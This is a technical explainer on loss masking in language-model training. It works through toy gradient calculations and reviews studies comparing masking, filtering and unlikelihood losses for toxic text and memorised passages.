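# Loss masking: what happens to the probability of text a language model is not trained to predict

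## What masking the loss changes and what it leaves alone

Loss masking trains a language model on a document but leaves chosen parts of the document out of the loss. The model still processes the masked parts and can use them to predict the text that follows, but it is not trained to predict them. Developers who fine-tune chat models often mask the user's messages to train only on the replies. Others mask passages that they fear the model might memorise, or abusive text that it should recognise but not write. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) argues for masking abusive text instead of filtering it out, because a model trained without toxic text responds poorly when a user sends it some.

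Masking the loss on a piece of text removes the training signal that would make the text more likely, without adding one that would make it less likely. How likely the text becomes depends on what the model learns from everything else it is trained on.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

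$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The probabilities add up to one, so no token can become more likely unless some other token becomes less so.

Training consists of showing the model real text and scoring its prediction of each token $x_i$ from the tokens before it, $x_{<i}$. The score is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$$

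Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss at a token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The training program computes the gradient of the total loss, the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

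*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits as $p - e_y$, where $p$ lists the model's probability for each possible next token and $e_y$ is a list with a one at the actual next token and zeros everywhere else. Each step therefore raises the actual token's logit in proportion to one minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

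### Target and context

Take the sentence "The code for the door is 7391, so write it down", and treat 7391 as a single token. The model has to predict 7391 from the six words before it. Then 7391 joins the prefix, and the model uses it in predicting "so", "write" and the rest. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the token's target role and its context role, and they write the objective with a separate copy of the text for each, a target copy $y$ and a context copy $c$:

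$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; c, y) = \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

In ordinary training the two copies are identical, so the distinction is easy to miss. A token's loss measures only how well the model predicted that token. Whatever the model learns from using the token shows up in the losses of later tokens.

A loss mask acts on the target copy alone. It is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that multiplies the losses:

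$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \sum_i m_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i m_i\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$$

If token $k$ has $m_k = 0$, its term in the gradient is $0 \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_k$, which is exactly zero for every parameter in the network. This is true whether the model gives 7391 a probability near 0 or near 1. Many training programs divide the total loss by the number of unmasked tokens, so masking part of a document also makes each remaining token count for slightly more.

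The loss mask is different from the attention mask, which transformers (the type of network behind almost all current language models) use to hide tokens from other positions in the text. Hiding 7391 from the words after it would stop the model from using it as context for those words, whereas the loss mask leaves it visible to them.

### Gradient still passes through a masked position

Masking a token guarantees only that the token contributes no loss. In an ordinary transformer, gradient from the loss on other tokens still passes through the masked position, and in almost any real training run the model's prediction there still changes.

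The gradient from later tokens reaches masked positions through attention. At each token, a transformer builds a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it refines layer by layer. In the attention step, each position takes in information from the hidden states of earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. At the word "is", the model builds the state from which it predicts 7391. At 7391, it builds the state from which it predicts the comma. The model uses both states when it processes later words. When the training program works backwards from the loss on "write", it follows those links into both states and adjusts the parameters that produced them to improve the prediction of "write", even though 7391 is masked.

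Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, give the bookkeeping. AlphaToken is a method for choosing which tokens of a training response to mask during fine-tuning, so it needs an account of what a token contributes beyond its own loss. They split the gradient at position $t$ like this:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\text{tot}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_t + \sum_{k>t}\sum_{l} \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial h_k^{l}}\,\frac{\partial h_k^{l}}{\partial h_t^{l-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t^{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

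The symbol $h_t^l$ is the hidden state in layer $l$ at the place where the model predicts token $t$. The product inside the sum is easiest to follow from right to left: how the parameters shaped the state at $t$, how that state fed into a later position $k$ one layer up, and how much the change there mattered to the loss on token $k$. A mask on token $t$ deletes $\nabla_\theta \ell_t$. It deletes nothing from the sum, which shrinks only if some of the later tokens have masks too. (The formula counts direct links from $k$ back to $t$ and leaves out longer chains through positions in between.)

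The middle factor determines how much gradient arrives. Liu and colleagues show that its main part is the attention weight that position $k$ puts on position $t$, multiplied by a fixed matrix of the layer. A masked stretch therefore receives a lot of gradient if later positions attend to it heavily, little if they barely attend to it, and none if it is at the very end of a document. Under the mask, the top layer's state at "is" gets no gradient because it is used only to predict 7391, but the states in all the layers below it do get gradient.

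The hidden states inside a long masked passage have no losses of their own, and Wang and colleagues build their method on this. Training changes the hidden state of a masked toxic word only in ways that help the model predict the harmless words after the passage. Wang and colleagues expect the model to learn what the toxic word means as a by-product.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much these routes matter by cutting them. Their "myopic" training keeps the loss on every token but blocks the gradient from later losses into earlier hidden states, whereas a loss mask removes losses and leaves the routes open. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million short sequences. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model with no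 access to earlier positions. Most of the information that later predictions needed from earlier hidden states was therefore present even without gradient from those predictions.

That result does not hold everywhere. Wu and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a two-layer network does well only if it computes a quantity before it needs it. Ordinary training brought the loss below 0.1, while myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26, the loss from always answering zero. On natural text, the gap widened with model size in a family of open models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The gradient from later tokens therefore seems to have a modest effect in small models and a larger one in big models. However, Wu and colleagues kept every token's own loss, whereas a masked position has no loss of its own to compete with that gradient, so their figures are at best a rough guide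 to what happens there.

AlphaToken offers some evidence from fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Google model on code. When they chose tokens using only the gradient of each token's own loss, the average test score was 54.7. When they also used the gradient from later tokens, the score rose to 56.2. The experiment tested a rule for picking tokens, so it supports the claim only indirectly.

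In a standard transformer, the two roles also share the same hidden states. The state at "is" is used both to predict the next token and as memory for later ones. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that gives each job its own stream of computation. At 1.6 billion parameters, it matched a standard transformer's loss with 2.6 times fewer training tokens, which suggests that the two jobs interfere with each other. Wu and colleagues found hardly any conflict in GPT-2, where serving later positions raised the loss on the current prediction by about 0.02. How badly the roles compete is unsettled, but because they share states, training that improves a prefix's states as context can also shift the predictions made from them.

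### The prediction moves because the parameters are shared

Even if someone also cut every attention route, the probability of 7391 after "The code for the door is" would still change, because the network applies the same parameters at every position of every document. Any update made to improve one prediction alters the others.

Ren gives a formula for this. Train a model for one small step on an example $x_u$ with correct answer $y_u$, then look at its log-probabilities on some other example $x_o$. They change by approximately

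$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap $p - e_y$ between prediction and answer on the example in training. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two examples are from the model's point of view, meaning how far their predictions depend on the same parameters in the same way. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one. Ren's demonstration uses handwritten digits. A step of training on an image of a 4 made the answer "4" more likely for an image of a 9, which looks rather like a 4, and left the predictions for an image of a 0 almost untouched.

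Over a whole pass through the training data the effects add up, and Ren separates an example's influence on itself from the influence of all the others:

$$\Delta(x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\Big[\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_o)\,\mathcal{G}(x_o,y_o) + \sum_{u \neq o}\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)\Big]$$

Let $x_o$ be the prefix "The code for the door is" and $y_o$ the masked token 7391. The mask removes $\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_o)\,\mathcal{G}(x_o,y_o)$, the influence of that token's own loss. The sum over other examples remains, including "The code for the gate is", "The password for the printer is", and any other document in which the same prefix leads to a different, unmasked word. If similar prefixes mostly lead to four-digit numbers, four-digit numbers will become more likely here too. If they mostly lead to ordinary words, 7391 will probably become less likely. Generalization here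 means this spread of influence from some positions to others through shared parameters.

The formula is an approximation for small steps, and Ren derives it for classifiers, which make one prediction per input, whereas a language model makes a sequence of predictions. Ren and Sutherland (2025) extend the analysis to language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyzes only the first token of a response, where the classifier formula applies directly. These analyses don't reliably predict how much a particular masked token's probability will change in a large model, but they do show why there is no reason to expect it to stay the same.

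### Deleting, penalising and anchoring

Developers have tools other than loss masking for dealing with harmful continuations, meaning text they do not want the model to produce after a given prefix.

Deleting the text, or filtering, takes it out of the training data altogether, so that the model meets it neither as target nor as context. An unlikelihood loss replaces the usual loss on an unwanted token with $-\log(1-p)$, which falls as the token's probability $p$ falls, so that training actively pushes the token down. A KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) adds a cost for departing from the predictions of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before training:

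$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v p_\theta(v) \log \frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The gradient of the unlikelihood loss on the unwanted token's logit is the token's probability, $p$, so the loss pushes hard when the token is likely and weakly when it is rare. The KL penalty is zero when the new model and the reference model agree. If the reference model gave 7391 a probability of one in a thousand, a penalty at that position pulls the new model's probability back towards one in a thousand, whether it has risen or fallen. Masking does not hold a prediction in place the way a strong KL penalty does.

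### As likely as before, compared with which model?

Saying that masking left a harmful continuation "as likely as before" means comparing two models, and the second could be any of at least three.

- The starting checkpoint is the saved model from just before the training in question. Comparing against it captures everything the training run did, including the effect of all the unmasked text.
- A model trained on the same documents without the mask differs only in having had a loss on the unwanted tokens. This comparison measures what the mask itself prevented.
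- A model that never saw the unwanted text, but otherwise had the same training, shows whether meeting the text as context made the model any more or less likely to produce it.

The measured effect of masking can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a model insults the user in 2 percent of its replies before training. After training on a batch of forum posts, it does so in 9 percent of replies with no mask, 4 percent with the insults masked, and 4 percent with the insults deleted. The rate with masking is less than half the rate with no mask, twice the rate before training, and the same as the rate with deletion. The doubling would come from the rest of the forum text, which the model was still trained to predict.

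When a model is trained from scratch, its starting checkpoint is not a useful baseline because an untrained network produces gibberish. The masked model can only be compared with a model trained without masking or a model trained without the text.

Published experiments do not always include all three. Wang and colleagues took a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, and repeated the last stretch of its training with toxic Reddit documents mixed in. Their "toxic baseline" trained on those documents with no mask. Two other models never saw the toxic sentences. The "low-risk baseline" got only the harmless sentences from Reddit, and the "control" finished its original training with no added Reddit text. The low-risk baseline is the better match for the masked model, because it separates the effect of toxic text from the effect of Reddit's general style. The control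 had about four billion more tokens of training than the starting checkpoint, though the two are easily confused.

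## A worked calculation of a masked token's probability

Suppose a training set contains the prefix "You are" 100 times. The next word is "kind" 60 times, "late" 20 times and "pond" 20 times, and "pond" is always the start of the insult "pond scum". The developer masks both words of the insult wherever they occur. Assume that every word is one token and that the model stores a separate set of logits for each prefix, like rows in a table, so training on one prefix doesn't affect the logits for any other. Real language models don't store separate logits for each prefix, so the later part of the calculation drops that assumption.

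### The insult's first word

Without a mask, the average loss over the 100 occurrences is

$$L = -0.6\log p(\text{kind}) - 0.2\log p(\text{late}) - 0.2\log q$$

where $q$ is the model's current probability for "pond". Each occurrence contributes the gradient $p - e_y$, so the average gradient on a word's logit is the model's probability for the word minus the word's frequency in the data. For "pond" that comes to $q - 0.2$. Training lowers the logit while $q$ is above 0.2, raises it while $q$ is below 0.2, and stops when the two agree. Ordinary training therefore settles at 0.60 for "kind", 0.20 for "late" and 0.20 for the insult.

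The mask deletes the last term of the loss. The average gradients on the three logits become

$$0.8\,p(\text{kind}) - 0.6, \qquad 0.8\,p(\text{late}) - 0.2, \qquad 0.8\,q$$

The factor 0.8 appears because 80 of the 100 occurrences still carry a loss, and each of those lowers the logit of every word except the one that came next. The first two gradients reach zero at $p(\text{kind}) = 0.75$ and $p(\text{late}) = 0.25$. These add up to one, leaving nothing for "pond". Its gradient stays positive while $q$ is above zero, so training keeps lowering its logit, and $q$ approaches zero without reaching it. The insult loses probability because training on "kind" and "late" lowers it through the softmax, and it no longer has a loss of its own to raise it again. This happens even though no term in the loss penalises the insult.

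"You are" is an example of a mixed context, a kind of prefix after which the training data contains both masked and unmasked next tokens. If word $v$ follows a prefix with frequency $d_v$, and a share $u_v$ of its occurrences there carry a loss, masked training settles at

$$p^*(v) = \frac{d_v\,u_v}{\sum_w d_w\,u_w}$$

Deleting the masked insults and training normally on the rest would produce the same predicted distribution after "You are".

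A short training run may stop well before this limit. The gradient on the insult's logit is proportional to $q$, so it shrinks as the insult becomes less probable. With plain gradient descent at a fixed step size, going from 2 percent to 0.2 percent takes roughly ten times as many steps as going from 20 percent to 2 percent.

### Adding an unlikelihood loss

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their method that applies an unlikelihood loss to the toxic token instead of masking it. The gradient of that loss on the insult's logit is $\frac{1}{1-q}\cdot q(1-q) = q$, and it applies at the 20 occurrences where the insult comes next. At each of the other 80, the ordinary loss on "kind" or "late" already pushes the insult's logit down by $q$. The average push is therefore $0.8q + 0.2q = q$, compared with $0.8q$ under masking alone. When $q$ is 0.2, the two pushes are 0.20 and 0.16. In both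 cases, the probabilities of "kind", "late" and the insult approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The explicit penalty adds little after "You are" because the ordinary loss on the harmless words already provides four-fifths of the push.

That proportion depends on how much of the data after the prefix is masked. If a share $\mu$ of the next tokens is masked, masking gives a push of $(1-\mu)q$ and unlikelihood still gives $q$. If masked insults made up 99 percent of what followed "You are", the limit under masking would still be zero, but the push would be only $0.01q$, and an ordinary training run would barely approach that limit.

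*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position, it keeps the usual loss on the real next word and adds a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on words that have already appeared in the text. A penalised word's logit then gets a downward push of $(1+\alpha)$ times its probability, where the usual loss contributes the 1 and the penalty contributes the $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues instead apply the penalty to the real next word itself, so no other word at that position gets a loss that would raise it specifically.

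### The insult's second word

In the data, the next word after "You are pond" is always "scum", and it is always masked. This makes "You are pond" a fully masked context, where no loss applies. The model's probability of "scum" in this context, $r$, therefore does not appear in the training loss. The loss is the same whether $r$ is 0.9 or 0.001, and the gradient on the logit is zero in both cases, so the loss does not determine the prediction.

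An unlikelihood loss does lower the logit of "scum" here, with a push of $r$, and takes $r$ towards zero. Each other word $v$ gets an upward push of $r\,p(v)/(1-r)$, which is proportional to its current probability. If "water" and "life" each had 5 percent before, they end up with about half each, even though neither word ever follows "You are pond" in the data.

| Training | "pond" after "You are" | "scum" after "You are pond" |
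|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | gradient $q - 0.2$, settles at 0.20 | gradient $r - 1$, settles at 1 |
| Masking | gradient $0.8q$, settles at 0 | gradient 0, undetermined |
| Unlikelihood on the insult | gradient $q$, settles at 0 | gradient $r$, settles at 0 |

Fully masked contexts also arise in methods unrelated to insults. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, mask a fraction of all training tokens so that the model cannot learn to recite whole passages. In their "goldfish loss", a fixed formula called a hash is applied to the few tokens before each token to determine whether it is masked, so the same run of words always gives the same result. They point out that if the formula uses only seven tokens, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", because the mask could fall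 on "Power" every time. That would be a problem for a model trained from scratch, but the masking would not push a model that already knew the name to forget it.

### Starting an insult and finishing one

A language model's probability for a whole phrase is the product of its probabilities for the parts:

$$P(\text{pond scum} \mid \text{You are}) = q \cdot r$$

Suppose the starting checkpoint has $q = 0.10$ and $r = 0.9$, so that it completes "You are" with the full insult 9 percent of the time. Masked training lowers $q$ to 0.01 and, under the table assumption, leaves $r$ at 0.9. The model now completes "You are" with the full insult 0.9 percent of the time, but it still adds "scum" after "You are pond" 90 percent of the time. Training with an unlikelihood loss might lower $q$ to 0.01 and $r$ to 0.05. The model would then produce the full insult after "You are" 0.05 percent of the time and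 add "scum" after "You are pond" 5 percent of the time.

How well masking appears to work therefore depends on the test prompts. A test that uses harmless prefixes mostly measures $q$, so masking should look nearly as good as unlikelihood. If the prompts contain the opening words of a harmful continuation, as they might when an attacker supplies the start of an answer, the test measures $r$, and masking may appear to have done nothing.

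Because the probabilities of the tokens multiply, masking can greatly reduce the chance that a model reproduces a long passage. Hans and colleagues give a toy calculation for a passage that a model has memorised so well that it predicts each token with probability 0.999. The model reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77.4 percent of the time. If every third token is masked, and the model can still guess the masked tokens with probability 0.95 "due to generalization", that chance falls to 1.06 percent. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98.4 to 75.3 percent.

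The result depends on the assumed probability of 0.95 for masked tokens. If the model could also guess them with probability 0.999, the mask would have no effect on recitation. To test whether recitation tends to fail at masked tokens, Hans and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on data that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times, with about a quarter of their tokens masked by the hash. When the model was made to recite a passage, it first departed from the text at a masked token 81.4 percent of the time. Its predictions in that experiment were therefore clearly worse at masked positions than at trained ones. Long verbatim passages are a favourable case for masking, however, because few other documents would help a model guess their exact wording.

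### When the classifier misses some insults

Developers usually rely on a classifier to decide which tokens to mask, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 90 percent of the insults and never flags a harmless word. Of the 20 insults after "You are", 18 have a mask and 2 do not. The limiting probability of "pond" is

$$q^* = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.02}{0.82} \approx 2.4\%$$

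That is about an eighth of the 20 percent that ordinary training would give. The unmasked insults get slightly more probability than their share of the data, because the denominator excludes the masked ones.

For the second word, the only next words after "You are pond" that still carry a loss are the 2 occurrences of "scum" that the classifier missed, so the same formula gives $0.1/0.1 = 1$. Perfect labels would have masked this context fully, but here the model is trained to predict only "scum". The probability approaches the same limit as without a mask, although more slowly because the gradient is a tenth of its usual size. The limiting probability of completing the insult is therefore 2.4 percent after "You are" and 100 percent after "You are pond".

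An unlikelihood loss works better with the same imperfect classifier, because at the second word it penalises 18 occurrences and rewards 2. The limiting probabilities are 2 percent for the first word, 10 percent for the second, and 0.2 percent for the whole insult. Masking and unlikelihood differ only slightly on the first word, but by a factor of ten on the second.

Hans and colleagues describe a version of the same problem. News articles circulate in many near-identical copies, and if each copy gets a different mask, a token masked in one is a target in another. The model would eventually learn the whole passage from the copies combined. Their hash is meant to prevent this by masking the same tokens in every copy.

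False alarms do less damage in a mixed context. If the developer lowers the classifier's threshold so that it catches 99 percent of insults but also masks 30 percent of harmless words, the limit for "pond" becomes $0.002/0.562$, or about 0.4 percent. The numerator has fallen tenfold and the harmless part of the denominator by less than a third. Consistent with this, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports from experiments with noisy labels that a poor classifier can still filter well if the developer accepts more false alarms. The model then trains on a smaller amount of harmless text.

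### When prefixes share parameters

The table assumption does not hold for a real network, which computes all its predictions with the same parameters. The assumption also makes "mixed context" sound more clear-cut than it is. A prefix of a few hundred words usually occurs only once in a real corpus, so if contexts must match exactly, almost every masked token late in a document has a fully masked context. In practice, a context is mixed when unmasked words follow other prefixes that the model treats in much the same way.

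The analysis of Ren and Sutherland makes "much the same way" precise. For a text with positions $l = 1, 2, \dots$, the one-step formula becomes a sum over positions. With the loss mask $m_l$ added, the change at an observed position $o$ is

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid o) = -\eta \sum_l m_l\,\mathcal{A}(o)\,\mathcal{K}(o,l)\,\mathcal{G}(l) + O(\eta^2)$$

$$\mathcal{A}(o) = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(\cdot \mid o)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{K}(o,l) = \nabla_\theta z(o)\,\nabla_\theta z(l)^\top, \qquad \mathcal{G}(l) = p(\cdot \mid l) - e_{y_l}$$

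The three factors have the same roles as in the classifier version, and in this form we can calculate them. The factor $\mathcal{K}(o,l)$ turns the gap $\mathcal{G}(l)$ into logit changes at the observed position, and $\mathcal{A}(o)$ subtracts their average, weighted by the current probabilities, from each word's change.

Take the undetermined prediction after "You are pond", and let the model train on another document, which contains the sentence "Tadpoles grow up in pond water". Suppose that after "Tadpoles grow up in pond" the model gives "water" 0.5, "life" 0.3 and "scum" 0.2. The gap is then $-0.5$ for "water", $+0.3$ for "life" and $+0.2$ for "scum". Suppose also that $\mathcal{K}$ simply carries each word's change over to the same word at the other prefix, with $\eta\mathcal{K}$ equal to 0.1. The logits after "You are pond" change by a tenth of the gap, with the sign reversed. The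 weighted average of those changes is $-0.017$, and subtracting it gives the changes in log-probability:

| Next word after "You are pond" | Probability before | Logit change | Log-probability change | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scum | 0.900 | −0.020 | −0.003 | 0.897 |
| water | 0.050 | +0.050 | +0.067 | 0.053 |
| life | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.013 | 0.049 |

Training on the sentence about tadpoles slightly lowered the probability of "scum" after "You are pond". Training on a sentence about gardening, "He skimmed off the pond scum", would instead have raised it from 0.900 to about 0.911, assuming the model made the same prediction before the last word. Neither sentence contains an insult, so a toxicity classifier would have no reason to mask any word in either.

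The same reasoning suggests that training on "You are kind" may do little to lower the probability of "scum" after "You are pond". The training lowers the logit of every word other than "kind" in proportion to that word's probability after "You are". "Scum" has hardly any probability there, so in this simplified form of $\mathcal{K}$, almost no reduction carries over to "scum" after "You are pond". In a real network, $\mathcal{K}$ is a full matrix that can link different words, so training on polite sentences might lower the logits of insulting words as a group. That would help masking considerably, but the formula alone does not show that it happens.

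Over a long run, the neglected $\eta^2$ terms can matter. For most of the reported trends, Ren also assumes that the relative strength of influence between examples stays fairly stable during training. Ren's experiments on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters agree with the analysis.

### What fills an undetermined prediction

Where no loss applies, the probability has to come from somewhere else. There are at least three sources, and they can act together.

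A pretrained model can already predict "scum" before fine-tuning, and masking the word does not remove that prediction. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a possible example. Its experiments used the goldfish loss, with half the tokens masked, to continue training large models on Wikipedia text. Memorisation fell to about the level of passages that the models had not trained on in the experiment. In a 405-billion-parameter model, however, it rose slightly as training went on, probably, the paper suggests, because the model had already memorised the masked tokens from Wikipedia during pretraining. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the multiplication above, since better predictions on the unmasked half raise the chance of reciting a whole passage if the model already knows the masked half.

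**Similar contexts.** The similar contexts here are the tadpoles and the gardener. Ren and Sutherland propose that the same kind of spillover explains some false statements that models make after fine-tuning, when they use phrases or facts from the answer to one question in the answer to another. If that is right, an unmasked answer can supply the wording for a masked one. Tokens that the developer masks in every document are an extreme case, because they are never targets in any similar context.

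**Copying from the prompt.** If a user has already written "pond scum" in the conversation, a model can predict "scum" after "pond" by repeating the phrase, and language models readily do this. Welleck and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained model's most likely next word was among the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the real next word in human text was among them 49 percent of the time. Models can also copy phrases they never saw in training. When Wang and colleagues asked an untuned OLMo 1B about invented authors whose names it could never have seen, 57.5 percent of its answers contained one of the names, mostly copied from the question. Rathi and Radford observed that models trained with medical text filtered out still produce medical terms when the prompt contains them, though they almost always use the terms wrongly.

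### Exact results and predictions

The product rule for phrases is exact for any language model. The average gradients on the logits at a given prefix are also exact, including $0.8q$ and $q$ for the first word of the insult, and 0 and $r$ for the second. These gradients follow from the definitions of the losses and don't depend on the network's internals.

The limits of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the 2.4 percent with missed labels, hold exactly for the table model and for a network that has enough capacity to fit each context separately and trains long enough to do so. A real run may stop early, and a real network has to make similar predictions for prefixes that it cannot fully tell apart. The figures for $r$, $\mathcal{K}$ and the starting checkpoint are illustrative.

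The calculation leads to several predictions that experiments on trained models could prove wrong. Where harmless alternatives are common, masking should make harmful text less likely than ordinary training does, and bring its probability close to what it would be under deletion. Inside a harmful passage, the probability of the opening words should fall further than that of the later ones. Unlikelihood training should have its largest advantage on prompts that already contain the start of the passage, and that advantage should grow when the classifier misses some of the harmful text. Whether the later words become more or less likely can't be predicted from the calculation without knowing what else the model trains on.

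## Toxic comments in continued pretraining

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate", and tested it mainly on toxic Reddit comments. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of OLMo 1B's training, which covered about 4 billion tokens. The Reddit documents made up about 212 million of those tokens, or 5 percent.

Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, had already been filtered for toxic text. Wang and colleagues added only Reddit documents that fail that filter, so they were training the model on a kind of text that was rare in its earlier data.

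### Three bands of toxicity

A classifier gave every Reddit sentence a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and Wang and colleagues sorted the sentences into three bands. Their five training conditions differ in what they do with each band:

| Condition | Not toxic (below 0.0001), 97M tokens | Possibly toxic (0.0001 to 0.99), 81M tokens | Definitely toxic (above 0.99), 34M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | absent | absent | absent |
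| Low-risk baseline | trained | absent | absent |
| Toxic baseline | trained | trained | trained |
| Masking | trained | masked | masked |
| Unlikelihood | trained | trained | penalised |

Every document failed the filter as a whole, yet nearly half the tokens are in sentences from the lowest toxicity band. That band is very narrow. A sentence with a score of 0.001 counts as possibly toxic, so the 115 million masked tokens must include plenty of harmless text. Masking a harmless sentence does little damage, but an unlikelihood loss trains the model not to produce it. When Wang and colleagues tried penalising the middle band, the model got slightly worse, so they penalised only the top band and trained normally on the middle one.

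As a result, the masking and unlikelihood models differ in two ways. One masks the definitely toxic sentences and the other penalises them, but the unlikelihood model was also trained to predict 81 million tokens of possibly toxic text that the masking model received only as context. No run masked only the definitely toxic sentences, so the results don't separate the two effects.

### How toxic the models' own text was

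Wang and colleagues measured toxic output using 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages, some of them already offensive. Each model continued each prompt by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, scored the continuations. They trained three models per method, each with a different data order and a different selection of Reddit documents.

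The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model, the control wrote the least, and the masked model came in between. Masking prevented most of the increase in toxicity that came from training on the same documents without a mask. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as better recognition of toxic text "without increasing its generation", which slightly overstates it, because the masked model still wrote more toxic text than the control.

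A second set of runs varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. These runs were shorter, at 1 billion tokens, so the largest amount made up about a third of the training data. As the amount of toxic text grew, toxicity rose much less under masking than under ordinary training. Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little, but the overall pattern is consistent with the calculation for mixed contexts.

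One likely reason toxicity rose even with the toxic sentences masked is that the model still trains on the harmless sentences in the same documents, and each larger dose contains more of them. It learns to write like a Reddit commenter, who is probably more likely than an encyclopedia writer to continue a rude opening rudely. The low-risk baseline is the right check on this explanation, but Wang and colleagues discuss it mainly for what it shows about recognition.

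### Recognising toxic comments

The case for masking toxic comments instead of deleting them depends on the model learning to recognize toxicity from them. Wang and colleagues tested this recognition with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. They trained each probe on 8,000 comments from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings, and tested it on 2,000 others. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

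The control was the worst at recognizing toxic text, and the low-risk baseline was no better, so training on harmless Reddit text was not enough. The masking and unlikelihood models both beat the toxic baseline, even though that model had trained on every toxic sentence in the ordinary way. With more toxic text, recognition kept improving under masking, which benefited more from the extra data than unlikelihood did.

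All the models improved at recognition after fine-tuning on 150,000 examples of instructions and replies. Both SLUNG variants still had the best trade-offs between recognition and toxic output.

It is unclear why a model should recognise abuse better if it never learns to produce it. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the hidden states of masked words serve only to predict the harmless text that follows. That can't be the full explanation, because the unlikelihood model also beat the toxic baseline, even though its penalised words have a loss of their own. The probes also show only that information about toxicity is easy to read off the hidden states. The original argument for keeping toxic text was that models trained without it respond poorly to toxic users, and Wang and colleagues did not measure replies to such users.

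### What the penalty cost on harmless text

Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 17 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 17 tokens. On unseen Dolma text, the four models with Reddit data in their training scored 10.82 or 10.83. On unseen, non-toxic Reddit text they differed:

| Model | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text |
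|---|---|
| Control | 18.78 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |
| Toxic baseline | 17.41 |
| Low-risk baseline | 17.19 |
| Masking | 17.14 |

The gap between masking and the low-risk baseline is within the variation between runs. This agrees with the table model in the worked calculation, where masking some next words gives the same predictions for the rest as deleting them. Ordinary training on the toxic sentences did slightly worse, perhaps because the model then assigns some probability to abuse where a harmless word comes next.

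The unlikelihood model improved on the control's average loss by about half as much as the masked model did. Its fairest comparison is with the toxic baseline, because those two models differed only in how they treated the definitely toxic band, which is less than 1 percent of the run. Penalising that band instead of training on it raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text from 17.41 to 17.91.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushes the model away from Reddit's style in general, including its harmless side. This may be because the classifier labels whole sentences, so the penalty falls on "you" and "the" as well as on the insult, in proportion to each word's probability. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after "You" and gives a particular insult 0.01 two words later, the penalty pushes "are" down sixty times as hard as the insult. Harmless sentences contain many of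 the same predictable words. Wang and colleagues think masking may be the better choice when the harmless text of a domain matters.

### An earlier comparison of filtering and penalties

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same trade-off two years earlier. It compared several ways of using a toxicity classifier during training, none of which was a loss mask. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens.

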